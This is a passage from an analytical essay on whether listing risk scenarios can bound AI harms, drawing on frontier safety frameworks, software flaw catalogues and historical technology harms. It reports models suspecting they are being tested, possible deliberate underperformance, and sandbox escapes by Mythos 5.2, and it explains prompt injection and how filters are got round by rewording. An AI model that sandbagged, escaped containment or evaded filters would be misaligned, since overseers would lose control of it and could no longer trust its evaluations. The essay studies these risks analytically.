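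Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about a model that pursues goals of its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator found, or deliberately do badly on a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. Such suspicion weakens the assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as outside them, though it isn't evidence of cheating.

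### Do the lists stay short?

Google has lengthened its list. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behavior systematically in high-stakes settings. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels to catch less extreme risks earlier.

Only the manipulation level clearly adds a new class of scenario, because most of the tracked levels concern kinds of harm that Google already covered. Google had also studied manipulation by AI before adding the level, so it already knew of the risk. Adding one domain in an update is slow compared with how quickly people find new uses for AI. Still, under the earlier framework, a model with strong manipulative abilities and no other dangerous ones would have reached no level, and its risk would have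 counted as acceptable.

Developers also revise existing thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to two of them, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Its argument that the risk from misaligned models is low includes a separate claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating this openly is good practice because critics can then challenge whether the threat list is complete without having to guess what the company assumed.

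Some harms have no bottleneck. Wisakanto and colleagues describe biased medical decisions that add up as more people use a system and other hospitals adopt similar models, and false information that gradually erodes trust in institutions. Both harms need only abilities that ordinary models already have, so P(B) is 1 and the inequality sets no limit below 100 percent on the chance of harm.

Developers could answer that their frameworks deal with sudden and severe harm, and that gradual harm leaves time to respond. That division of work is sensible if somebody else takes on the gradual harms. But slow damage can still be lasting, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that gradual changes to institutions may be harder to detect than a direct attack. A company that finds its model below every capability threshold has learned very little about gradual harms.

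### What happens after a model passes a threshold?

Some of the capability bottlenecks began to ease in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating in September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026), a Critical model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in well-protected real systems and develop attacks that exploit them.

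A second model, GPT-6 Cyber, has since received the same rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released it to a small group of vetted customers on November 5. The model helped produce working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. The model's ability no longer usefully limits the risk from attacks that need no more than this.

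A short list of necessary capabilities may still bound the space for the hardest targets. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, an Italian report on OpenAI's safety document, says that GPT-6 Cyber completed 90 of 288 test challenges and Astra completed 96, but that GPT-6 Cyber couldn't defeat the fully protected targets and solved none of the 15 hardest cases. Passing a threshold therefore removes a bottleneck for some attacks but not others.

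AI capabilities have advanced less in biology. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Anthropic had judged that an earlier model's weaknesses ruled out CB-2, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. These weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

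Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which teams of experts wrote research proposals with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no proposal so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged how new its ideas were.

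thezvi agrees with this decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed it. This is a fair complaint. If scores rise a little with each model and nobody has fixed a number in advance, the company can always find that the latest rise was too small. A number doesn't settle everything either. Anthropic's measures for AI research look for a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and thezvi reports that METR had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times inside the company, possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, but an uncertainty this wide can put the same system on either side of a threshold.

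### Can novices do the laboratory work?

When a model gains the knowledge an attack needs, defenders of the bottleneck argument can point to other things the attacker still lacks. For biological weapons, one of these is hands-on laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models supply it.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories commonly use.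 The researchers who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the group with only the internet (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is decent evidence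 against a very large effect in 2025, but it can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

The study also used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. About 40 percent of the group with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People might do better if they had more practice using models, or if the models were better at teaching manual skills.

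Laboratory skill was never an absolute barrier, either. About one novice in 15 completed the core tasks with only the internet for help, though they worked in an equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Trained scientists already have the skill. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. A trial with novices is weak evidence of how much a model would help such scientists.

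### Materials, access and safeguards

An attacker also needs materials and somewhere to work. Hong and colleagues provided both, so their trial didn't measure how much these needs would hold people back. Developers' tests of models can't measure this either. Suppliers of equipment and biological materials control this barrier and may keep it in place however capable the models become. There is no comparable barrier to cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer and a connection to the target.

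Access to the model is another barrier, which developers control. In November, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is broadly available but blocks most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity work. Mythos 5.2 has fewer restrictions, and organizations generally have to apply to use it. OpenAI checks who its GPT-6 Cyber customers are and how they plan to use the model.

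Safeguards can greatly affect what users can get a model to do. Infobae reports that in a test on known flaws in common programs, GPT-6 Astra refused every task with its safeguards on, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and a model that refuses a plain request may still comply with a disguised one.

A barrier of this kind is also easier to remove than a lack of ability. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes 11 months in which Anthropic's filters didn't cover conversations with its contractors. Companies also change their filters on purpose. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent because too many harmless requests were triggering them. Fewer blocks needn't mean weaker protection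 if the filter has become more accurate. Help Net Security reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40 percent with Fable 5.2, whose safeguards Anthropic calls as robust as before.

The difference between inability and safeguards matters most when someone is trying to get around the safeguards. Each rewording of a request gives an attacker another chance to get past a filter, but rewording doesn't help if the model can't do the task. Agents may also try to get around the barriers that contain them. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. The model still used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, or more than 50, down from 39 percent for Mythos 5.

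Companies therefore use several barriers at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists training models to behave well, isolating them during research, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring use. Using several barriers helps much less when a single cause defeats more than one of them. For example, an attacker who steals a model's weights can run it without filters or monitoring.

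One company's barriers also can't keep a capability out of reach if another company offers it freely. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping its safeguards intact for a year. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Google says some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. Its framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do when deciding whether a release is acceptable, because a new model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available with few safeguards. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but it doesn't lower the total risk, and several companies that follow it could all release dangerous models.

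Restricting access may then mostly provide time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, describes the present as a brief period in which AI gives defenders of computer systems a "potentially temporary" advantage. It urges them to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to attack becomes widespread.

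## How does software security manage flaws it cannot list in advance?

The everyday work of software security is finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers use them. Nobody in the field has ever had a complete list of the flaws in a large program, yet banks, hospitals and power companies depend on such programs.

Security specialists track flaws at two levels. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has an entry for each publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has an entry for each kind of mistake that causes such flaws. If a photo app and a printer both accept a file name without checking its length, the two flaws get separate CVE entries but share a CWE entry. A CVE entry is therefore something like a single scenario, and a CWE entry is like a scenario class.

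### Many more flaws, few new kinds

The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 39,718 new CVE entries in 2024, 47,801 in 2025, and 100,928 in 2026 by November 21. The list of kinds has barely grown. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) gives 956 weaknesses at the end of October, while a version that MITRE released in 2025 had 943. (MITRE is the American non-profit organization that maintains the list.)

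Part of the stability in these figures comes from how people use the list, so the figures support the defenders of enumeration less than they seem to. Anyone who reports a flaw picks from the existing entries, so a new kind of mistake can be filed under an old one until MITRE's editors add an entry for it. The October release added 16 weaknesses. One of them, which MITRE describes as filling a gap in the list, covers chip designs that behave differently in simulation than they do once engineers turn them into circuits.

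CWE entries are fairly narrow, unlike the subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. MITRE's *2025 key insights* (2025) explains that CWE has four levels, from abstract "pillars" down to variants that may apply to a single programming language. MITRE recommends using the two narrowest levels whenever possible. It says pillars are rarely useful for describing the cause of a flaw. Similarly, a row called "misuse" would be little help in a risk estimate.

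### How Android removed most of one class

A program written in C or C++ must manage its own memory. If it reserves room for a 10-character name and a user sends 50 characters, the program writes the other 40 over whatever comes next in memory, unless the programmer included a length check. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can sometimes make the computer run his own commands. This is called a memory-safety error. Other examples are reading past the end of the reserved space and using memory after the program has released it.

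Programmers can look for these mistakes one at a time. They can also write in a memory-safe language, such as Rust, Java or Kotlin, which rules the mistakes out in ordinary code without anyone needing to know where they would have been. A Rust program that tries to write an eleventh character into a space for ten will stop instead. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, also rejects ordinary code that might use memory after giving it up.

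Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory-safety errors made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. Google (2024) put the share at 24 percent for 2024, and Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that it fell below 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory-safety errors also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common.

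The team achieved this while leaving most of the old code alone. Google explains the result by how long flaws survive. If flaws last λ years on average before somebody finds and fixes them, the share remaining after *t* years is

share remaining = e^(−t/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as in Google's simulation, about 135 of 1,000 existing flaws remain after five years. New flaws replace the fixed ones as long as developers keep writing unsafe code, but once developers stop writing it, the total drops quickly without anyone rewriting the old code.

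However, these lifetimes come from flaws that somebody found, and undiscovered flaws could be much older. Even by the formula, about 27 of the 1,000 would remain after nine years. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes the most serious flaw in that November's Android update, a memory-safety error in a file with a copyright notice from 2017. It could let an attacker take over a phone without the owner touching anything, although Google had not confirmed any attacks.

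New code isn't perfectly safe either. Programmers sometimes have to switch off some of Rust's checks, for example to communicate with hardware. They do this in sections marked "unsafe," which make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code. Vander Stoep reports one memory-safety flaw in 5 million lines of Rust, which the team caught before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically for Android's C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be five times as high, which would still be a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. People have also had less time to find flaws in the newer code.

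Google says the same approach has eliminated other classes of flaw, including cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a website to run code in another visitor's browser. Yet SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that cross-site scripting came first in MITRE's 2025 ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses. One company can remove a class of flaw from its own software while it remains common elsewhere.

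### A class that nobody had listed

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that didn't fit the threat models of the time. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions it will need next and runs them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away. Engineers had generally treated this discarded work as harmless because programs never received the results.

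But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Suppose a program has a list of ten items and correctly checks that each request is for one of them. An attacker asks for item 5,000, whose position in memory happens to hold part of a password. The processor guesses that the check will succeed, reads that part of the password and uses it to look up a second piece of data. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the second piece of data stays in the cache. The attacker can then time how quickly the computer fetches different pieces of data to work out which one was looked up, and so what that part of the password was.

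This is one form of Spectre, which affected nearly all modern processors. A memory-safe language doesn't prevent it, because the program's check is already correct. Meltdown worked mainly on Intel chips and let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the operating system. Processors had used speculative execution for about two decades when the two flaws were disclosed.

Critics of enumeration need an example of a scenario that a diligent team with every incentive to look would have missed. The chip flaws come closer than the valves at Fukushima, because chipmakers employed many security experts and had a great deal to lose. But they also had strong reasons to make their chips faster, and researchers had published attacks based on cache timing more than a decade earlier. Several teams found the flaws independently in 2017, so a determined search might have succeeded sooner.

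Once researchers understood the mechanism, they looked for flaws related to Spectre and Meltdown and found many. Speculative-execution flaws became a class with its own defenses, some of which made computers slower. There is little public evidence that criminals ever used the original two flaws on a large scale. A class of flaws missing from the list can thus affect almost every computer without causing much known harm.

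### What share of flaws do attackers use?

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use a published flaw in the next 30 days. Earlier research behind it found that attackers had used roughly 5 percent of published flaws, but more recent counts are lower. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) cites data from the security company VulnCheck showing a steady share of about 1.4 percent. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports a Google study that found a share of 0.23 percent for flaws disclosed in 2026.

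These counts depend on which attacks somebody noticed. The flaws in Google's percentage were also at most eight months old, so attackers may yet use more of them. All three figures still imply that most of the known danger comes from a small part of the list, so the number of entries is a poor measure of risk.

The Google study also shows how much attackers use flaws that aren't on the list yet. Greig (2026), in *Google*, defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploit before the product's maker knows about it.

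| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 127 | 141 |
| Zero-days per month, on average | 8 | 11 |
| Zero-days over the whole period | about 96 | about 88 |
| Zero-days as a share of exploited flaws | about 76% | about 62% |

If both counts cover the same set of flaws, most of the flaws that attackers exploited were missing from the public list when the attacks began. This supports the claim that an incomplete list can leave out much of the danger. But the table counts flaws rather than victims, and many more attackers can exploit a flaw once it becomes public. Google saw one group use a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week.

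A zero-day also usually belongs to a known class of weakness, so a safeguard against that class may already cover it, even if no one has listed the flaw itself. For example, writing in Rust can protect a team from a memory-safety error it has never heard of.

### Working with an unfinished list

Several common practices assume that someone will always find another flaw. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds one tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing. The main chipmakers had about half a year to prepare for the announcement of Spectre and Meltdown. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Outsiders may try things the company's own engineers would not, so the search depends less on one team's imagination.

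Makers then have to release a patch, and users have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to first attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Clubic. For one flaw in a device that controls supermarket refrigerators, attackers made their first attempt after an hour and 40 minutes. The maker had stopped issuing patches for that device in March. Many phones also go unpatched, since 43.6 percent of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the November fix.

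Least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs for its job, also protects against flaws that nobody has found. If the part of a phone that makes thumbnails can't read messages or use the network, an attacker who takes it over still has to break through another barrier. The phone's designers don't need to know which flaw the attacker will use, but they do need to know what each permission makes possible. OpenAI's designers did not know this before the attack on Hugging Face.

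Security teams also have to decide which known flaws can wait. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to try to analyze every CVE entry and add details such as a severity score. NIST (2026) announced that from April 15 it would prioritize certain groups of flaws, after submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. It concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and lets users request an analysis of any entry.

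### When AI joins the search

New monthly CVE entries rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,004 in October. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of this growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Epoch AI links a jump in reports to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced on April 7 and offered to selected partners for securing their software. But in Epoch AI's figures, entries fell slightly from March to April and grew fastest between July and October. A delay is plausible because software makers need time to prepare fixes before anyone publishes the flaws.

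*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had credited Anthropic's own program with 442 CVE entries by November 9, roughly 0.5 percent of the year's total. This count may be too low, since CVE entries have no standard way to record that an AI system found a flaw, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

Changes in reporting can also increase the total. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributed the unexpected growth up to April almost entirely to two organizations that had greatly expanded their reporting, rather than to less secure software. This explanation predates the much larger rise in the summer.

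Even the length of the list was hard to forecast. In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicted about 59,000 entries for the year, with a 90 percent chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). If the pace of early November continues, the year will end with about 124,000, above the top of that range. FIRST was counting something well defined and had years of data, but a new method of searching changed the trend within months.

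The new flaws also appear to be more serious. In the Google study, half of those that AI had probably found could let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely, compared with 26 percent of the rest. Google's analysts think this is largely because security teams direct AI at the most sensitive parts of their systems. They also warn that attackers may be using AI to study patches and work out how to exploit the flaws they fix.

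Some human reviewers could not keep up. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in July, a record at the time, and more than a thousand in November. So far, the new flaws seem to belong mostly to known classes, since CWE grew little while the number of CVE entries more than doubled. But AI tools may mostly find the kinds of flaw that people already know to look for, and MITRE may take years to recognize new kinds.

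### Does AI have classes like these?

Two lists serve roughly the same purpose for AI as CWE does for software. ATLAS, also from MITRE, catalogs techniques used to attack AI systems. The OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications, from a non-profit group known for a similar list about websites, includes prompt injection, poisoned training data and "excessive agency", which covers agents with more permissions or independence than they need. Both lists focus on attacks against AI systems and weaknesses in the products built around them. They aren't meant to cover every harm that a working AI system could cause.

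The software around a model often fails in familiar ways. In April 2026 MITRE added a view that collects AI-related weaknesses from CWE, and that release contained no new weaknesses. Google's analysts tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. In the programs that companies use to run models, nearly a quarter of the flaws disclosed in 2026 came from two old mistakes: leaving an interface open without a login, and letting an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf.

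Prompt injection is a more difficult case. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, as in the attack on the firm's e-mail agent. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which came second in MITRE's 2025 ranking. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a careless website pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can type a command of his own and make the database run it. Programmers have a general fix: they send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

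A language model has no equally firm separation. It reads the developer's instructions and the stranger's e-mail as one sequence of tokens, and it is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language. Developers can train a model to ignore suspicious instructions and can add filters. Attacks then succeed less often, but there is no guarantee that a newly worded attack will fail. No general fix seems to have existed by November 2026. Google's analysts describe attackers using prompt injection that year to exploit agent-building tools such as Flowise and Langflow, though the analysts had confirmed attacks on only a handful of AI-related flaws.

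| | Memory-safety error | Prompt injection | Harmful advice from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers define the failure precisely? | Yes, as the use of memory outside the permitted space or time | Partly, since an e-mail may contain instructions the user wants followed | Rarely, since the same answer can help one person and harm another |
| Can they fix a single case? | Yes, by correcting the code | Often, but another wording may still work | Often, but another wording may still work |
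| Can they remove the whole class? | Almost entirely, in new code | Not within the model, as far as anyone has shown | Not within the model, as far as anyone has shown |

The definition matters most, because a compiler can enforce a rule about memory without knowing what the program is for. "Never help anyone cause harm" cannot be enforced that way, so a developer who wants a model to follow it has to rely on examples, and the model may apply them differently to requests that nobody tested.

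A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it for every customer on the same day, while a phone update has to wait for manufacturers to release it and owners to install it. Developers who publish their models' weights don't have this advantage.

Developers can also enforce precise rules outside the model, such as blocking all of the e-mail agent's outgoing messages. Blocking only messages that contain customers' records would let the agent keep answering customers, but the software would have to recognize a record even if the agent had translated or summarized it.

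## Were the major harms of earlier general-purpose technologies foreseen?

Steam engines, electricity, cars and computers offer a longer record than the few decades of experience with software flaws that nobody can list. They all spread into uses their inventors hadn't planned and caused serious harm, so historians can check whether anybody foresaw it. If people usually did, a careful list of AI scenarios should catch most of the major harms, but critics of enumeration have a stronger case if the worst harms usually surprised everyone.

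*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines general-purpose technologies by three features: many industries use them as inputs, they have a lot of room to improve, and their improvement makes research in those industries more productive. Its examples are the steam engine, the electric motor, and semiconductors and computers. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) adds the internet, and DeSantis (2024) counts the car among the common examples. The third feature makes listing harms the most difficult, because other people keep inventing things with the technology that its makers can't know in advance.

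### What counts as foreseeing a harm?

People can foresee the kind of harm a technology will cause, its mechanism or its scale. With cars, the kind is that they hit people, the mechanism is that a heavy machine moves too fast for its driver to stop in time, and the scale is the roughly 1.2 million people who now die on the world's roads each year. In a risk estimate, naming the kind adds a scenario class to the list, while judging the scale requires a probability and a severity.

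People can warn of a harm before a technology is introduced, before it is widely used, or only once it is in wide use. Early warnings are the most useful, since changing a design is cheaper than replacing millions of machines.

A warning also has to reach the people who make the decisions. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of case studies, distinguishes institutional ignorance, where somebody knows about the hazard but the decision-makers don't, from societal ignorance, where nobody knows. Better communication can fix institutional ignorance, so only societal ignorance supports the claim that a list of possible harms can't be finished.

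Hindsight distorts this kind of inquiry. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* tells how William Orton, president of Western Union, turned down Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in 1876. Orton is famous for this because the telephone succeeded, and hardly anyone remembers the executives who turned down inventions that failed. A historian who knows how a technology turned out can usually find an old pamphlet that predicted it, and can easily overlook the pamphlets that predicted something else. Famous examples may also be unusual, since a disaster that surprised everybody makes a better story than one that engineers had expected.

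### Steam and coal

Londoners were complaining about coal smoke in the 13th century, and in 1661 the writer John Evelyn blamed it for damaging their lungs. Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine about 50 years later. People were therefore familiar with the kind of harm and its broad mechanism before steam power existed, but they had not seen it at the scale it later reached. In December 1952 a few days of smog in London killed about 4,000 people by the official estimate, and perhaps 12,000 by later ones.

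Engineers also knew boilers could explode. James Watt thought high-pressure steam was too dangerous to use, and an early high-pressure boiler exploded at Greenwich in 1803, killing several people. High-pressure engines spread anyway because they were smaller and more powerful. In 1865, boiler explosions on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed well over 1,000 people.

Global warming is harder to classify as foreseen or unforeseen. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. Today's best estimate is about 3. He also understood that burning coal adds carbon dioxide to the air. But his prediction came after steam engines had been in wide use for most of a century, and he expected a warmer climate to be pleasant.

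He was also wrong about the speed. Historians usually report that he expected a large rise to take about 3,000 years at the rate at which people were then burning coal. Suppose instead that burning grows at a rate *g* each year. After *T* years, people have burned as much as

(e^(gT) − 1) / g

years of burning at the original rate. With growth of 2 percent a year, a little below the actual average since 1896, this reaches 3,000 when *T* is about 206. The chemistry is the same in both calculations, and the second differs only in allowing for how widely people would use the technology.

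### Electricity

Electric shocks and fires were easy to foresee. A live wire killed a stage carpenter in Lyon in 1879, three years before Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. American fire insurers issued rules for wiring in the early 1880s. Edison warned loudly about alternating current, which his competitors sold. The danger was real, though he had a commercial reason to exaggerate it. Insulation, fuses and inspections kept these harms manageable as electricity spread.

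Blackouts were an obvious possibility as soon as a town depended on one power station, but people took longer to appreciate how they could spread. Utilities connected their networks so that one could help another through a failure, but the same connections could spread a failure across a whole region. On November 9, 1965, a protective relay in Ontario disconnected a transmission line. The relay worked as set, but its setting was too low for the load on the line. The power shifted to neighboring lines and overloaded them, and about 30 million people lost electricity. Investigators needed most of a week to trace the cause to the relay.

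### Cars

British lawmakers worried about self-propelled vehicles before anybody had built a practical gasoline car. An 1865 law required a person with a red flag to walk in front of steam-powered road vehicles. Nobody at the time could have sensibly estimated road deaths a century later, because those depended on how many people would buy cars and how fast they would drive.

Los Angeles smog is a much better example of a missing scenario. In 1943 a stinging haze settled on the city, and residents blamed a factory that made an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The haze continued after the factory cut its fumes. Americans already owned about 40 million cars when the Caltech chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out, around 1950, that sunlight was turning unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides, largely from cars, into ozone and other irritants.

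Careful tests of a single car would not have revealed this harm. The exhaust pipe emits very little ozone, which forms later in the open air and becomes a problem where there are many cars, strong sunlight, and hills that trap the air. This resembles failures of composition in AI systems, where each part passes its test but the combined system fails. Many people had also expected cars to make cities cleaner, since horses left manure in the streets.

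### Computers and the internet

A task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported to the US Defense Department in 1970 on computers that many people could use at once. Few organizations had such computers yet, but the task force warned that outsiders could break in, that insiders could plant hidden entrances in software, and that no available technology could secure a system open to untrusted users. The report was classified until 1975, so most of the engineers who designed the next generation of systems couldn't read it.

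Two years after Ware's report, a study for the US Air Force described an attack that exploited a missing length check, a type of memory-safety error that Android's engineers were still removing half a century later. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that exploited this mistake and several others to copy itself from one computer to the next. The Morris worm slowed or disabled about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. John Brunner had described a self-spreading program in a 1975 novel, and researchers at Xerox had reported in 1982 that an experimental worm got out of control. Engineers could therefore have read about both the method and the outcome years before the Morris worm.

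Fraud and political manipulation are old, so anyone could have predicted that people would attempt them online. Their later forms were harder to predict. A swindler could reach millions of people at almost no cost, and a propagandist could run thousands of fake accounts on services that promote whatever gets attention. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024.

Experts did well at predicting how people would use the technology. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* looks back at a 1982 report on screen-based information services. Predicting what would go wrong takes more work. *A Technology Assessment Methodology* (1971), which covered computer networks, asked assessors to trace the second- and third-level consequences of each use. Its pilot studies lacked the time and money for complete assessments. Garrick gives a similar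 explanation for the gaps in reactor studies.

### Leaded gasoline and CFCs

Two chemical products make a useful comparison, though they aren't general-purpose technologies. Each had a limited range of uses, and nobody built whole industries of new inventions on them. Thomas Midgley of General Motors played a leading part in developing both.

In 1921 Midgley's team discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Physicians had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In 1924 several workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the additive, and in 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhaust would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before governments noticed. In 1926 a federal committee found no good reason for a ban but recommended further study. For decades afterward, the additive's manufacturers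 paid for most of the research. The last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars stopped in 2021.

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), which date from 1928, replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. They seemed harmless because they hardly reacted with anything. But that stability lets them survive until they reach the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. Before then, even the possibility of an ozone hole was "unappreciated," according to the European Environment Agency. When British scientists reported the hole in 1985, it was another surprise, because the models of the time had predicted a slow, general thinning.

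### Counting the failures

The table shows the results of the test for all these harms. "After" means that nobody seems to have clearly foreseen that aspect before the technology was widely used.

| Harm | Kind | Mechanism | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam: boiler explosions | Before wide use | Before wide use | After |
| Coal: local smoke | Before introduction | Before introduction | After |
| Coal and oil: global warming | After | After | After |
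| Electricity: shocks and fires | Before wide use | Before wide use | Before wide use |
| Electricity: regional blackouts | Before wide use | After | After |
| Cars: crashes | Before introduction | Before introduction | After |
| Cars: photochemical smog | After | After | After |
| Computers: break-ins and worms | Before wide use | Before wide use | After |
| Internet: fraud and manipulation | Before introduction | After | After |
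| *Comparison:* leaded gasoline | Before introduction | Before wide use | Before wide use |
| *Comparison:* CFCs and ozone | After | After | After |

Among the nine harms from general-purpose technologies, people named the kind of harm before wide use in seven cases and the mechanism in five, but judged the scale correctly in only one. The two harms that nobody named were failures of imagination. In the other seven cases, the usual mistake was to misjudge how large the problem would become. Boilers and computer security also involved neglect, since people kept building designs that experts had called unsafe.

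Nine famous cases can't support a percentage, and some of the entries are debatable. Counting fraud and manipulation separately would add a row to one side. A law about steam vehicles might not count as foresight of car crashes, and Arrhenius might deserve credit for foreseeing warming, since more than 95 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has entered the air since his paper.

A count of cases also treats them as equally serious. Global warming is one of the two failures of imagination, and it may well cause more harm than the harms in several other rows combined. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a single unlisted scenario accounts for most of the expected loss. But a warning would still have been useful long after 1712. A risk assessor in 1900 who had read Arrhenius, and who doubted his view that warming would be welcome, could have listed it while most of the damage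 was still to come.

### Forecasts about the telephone

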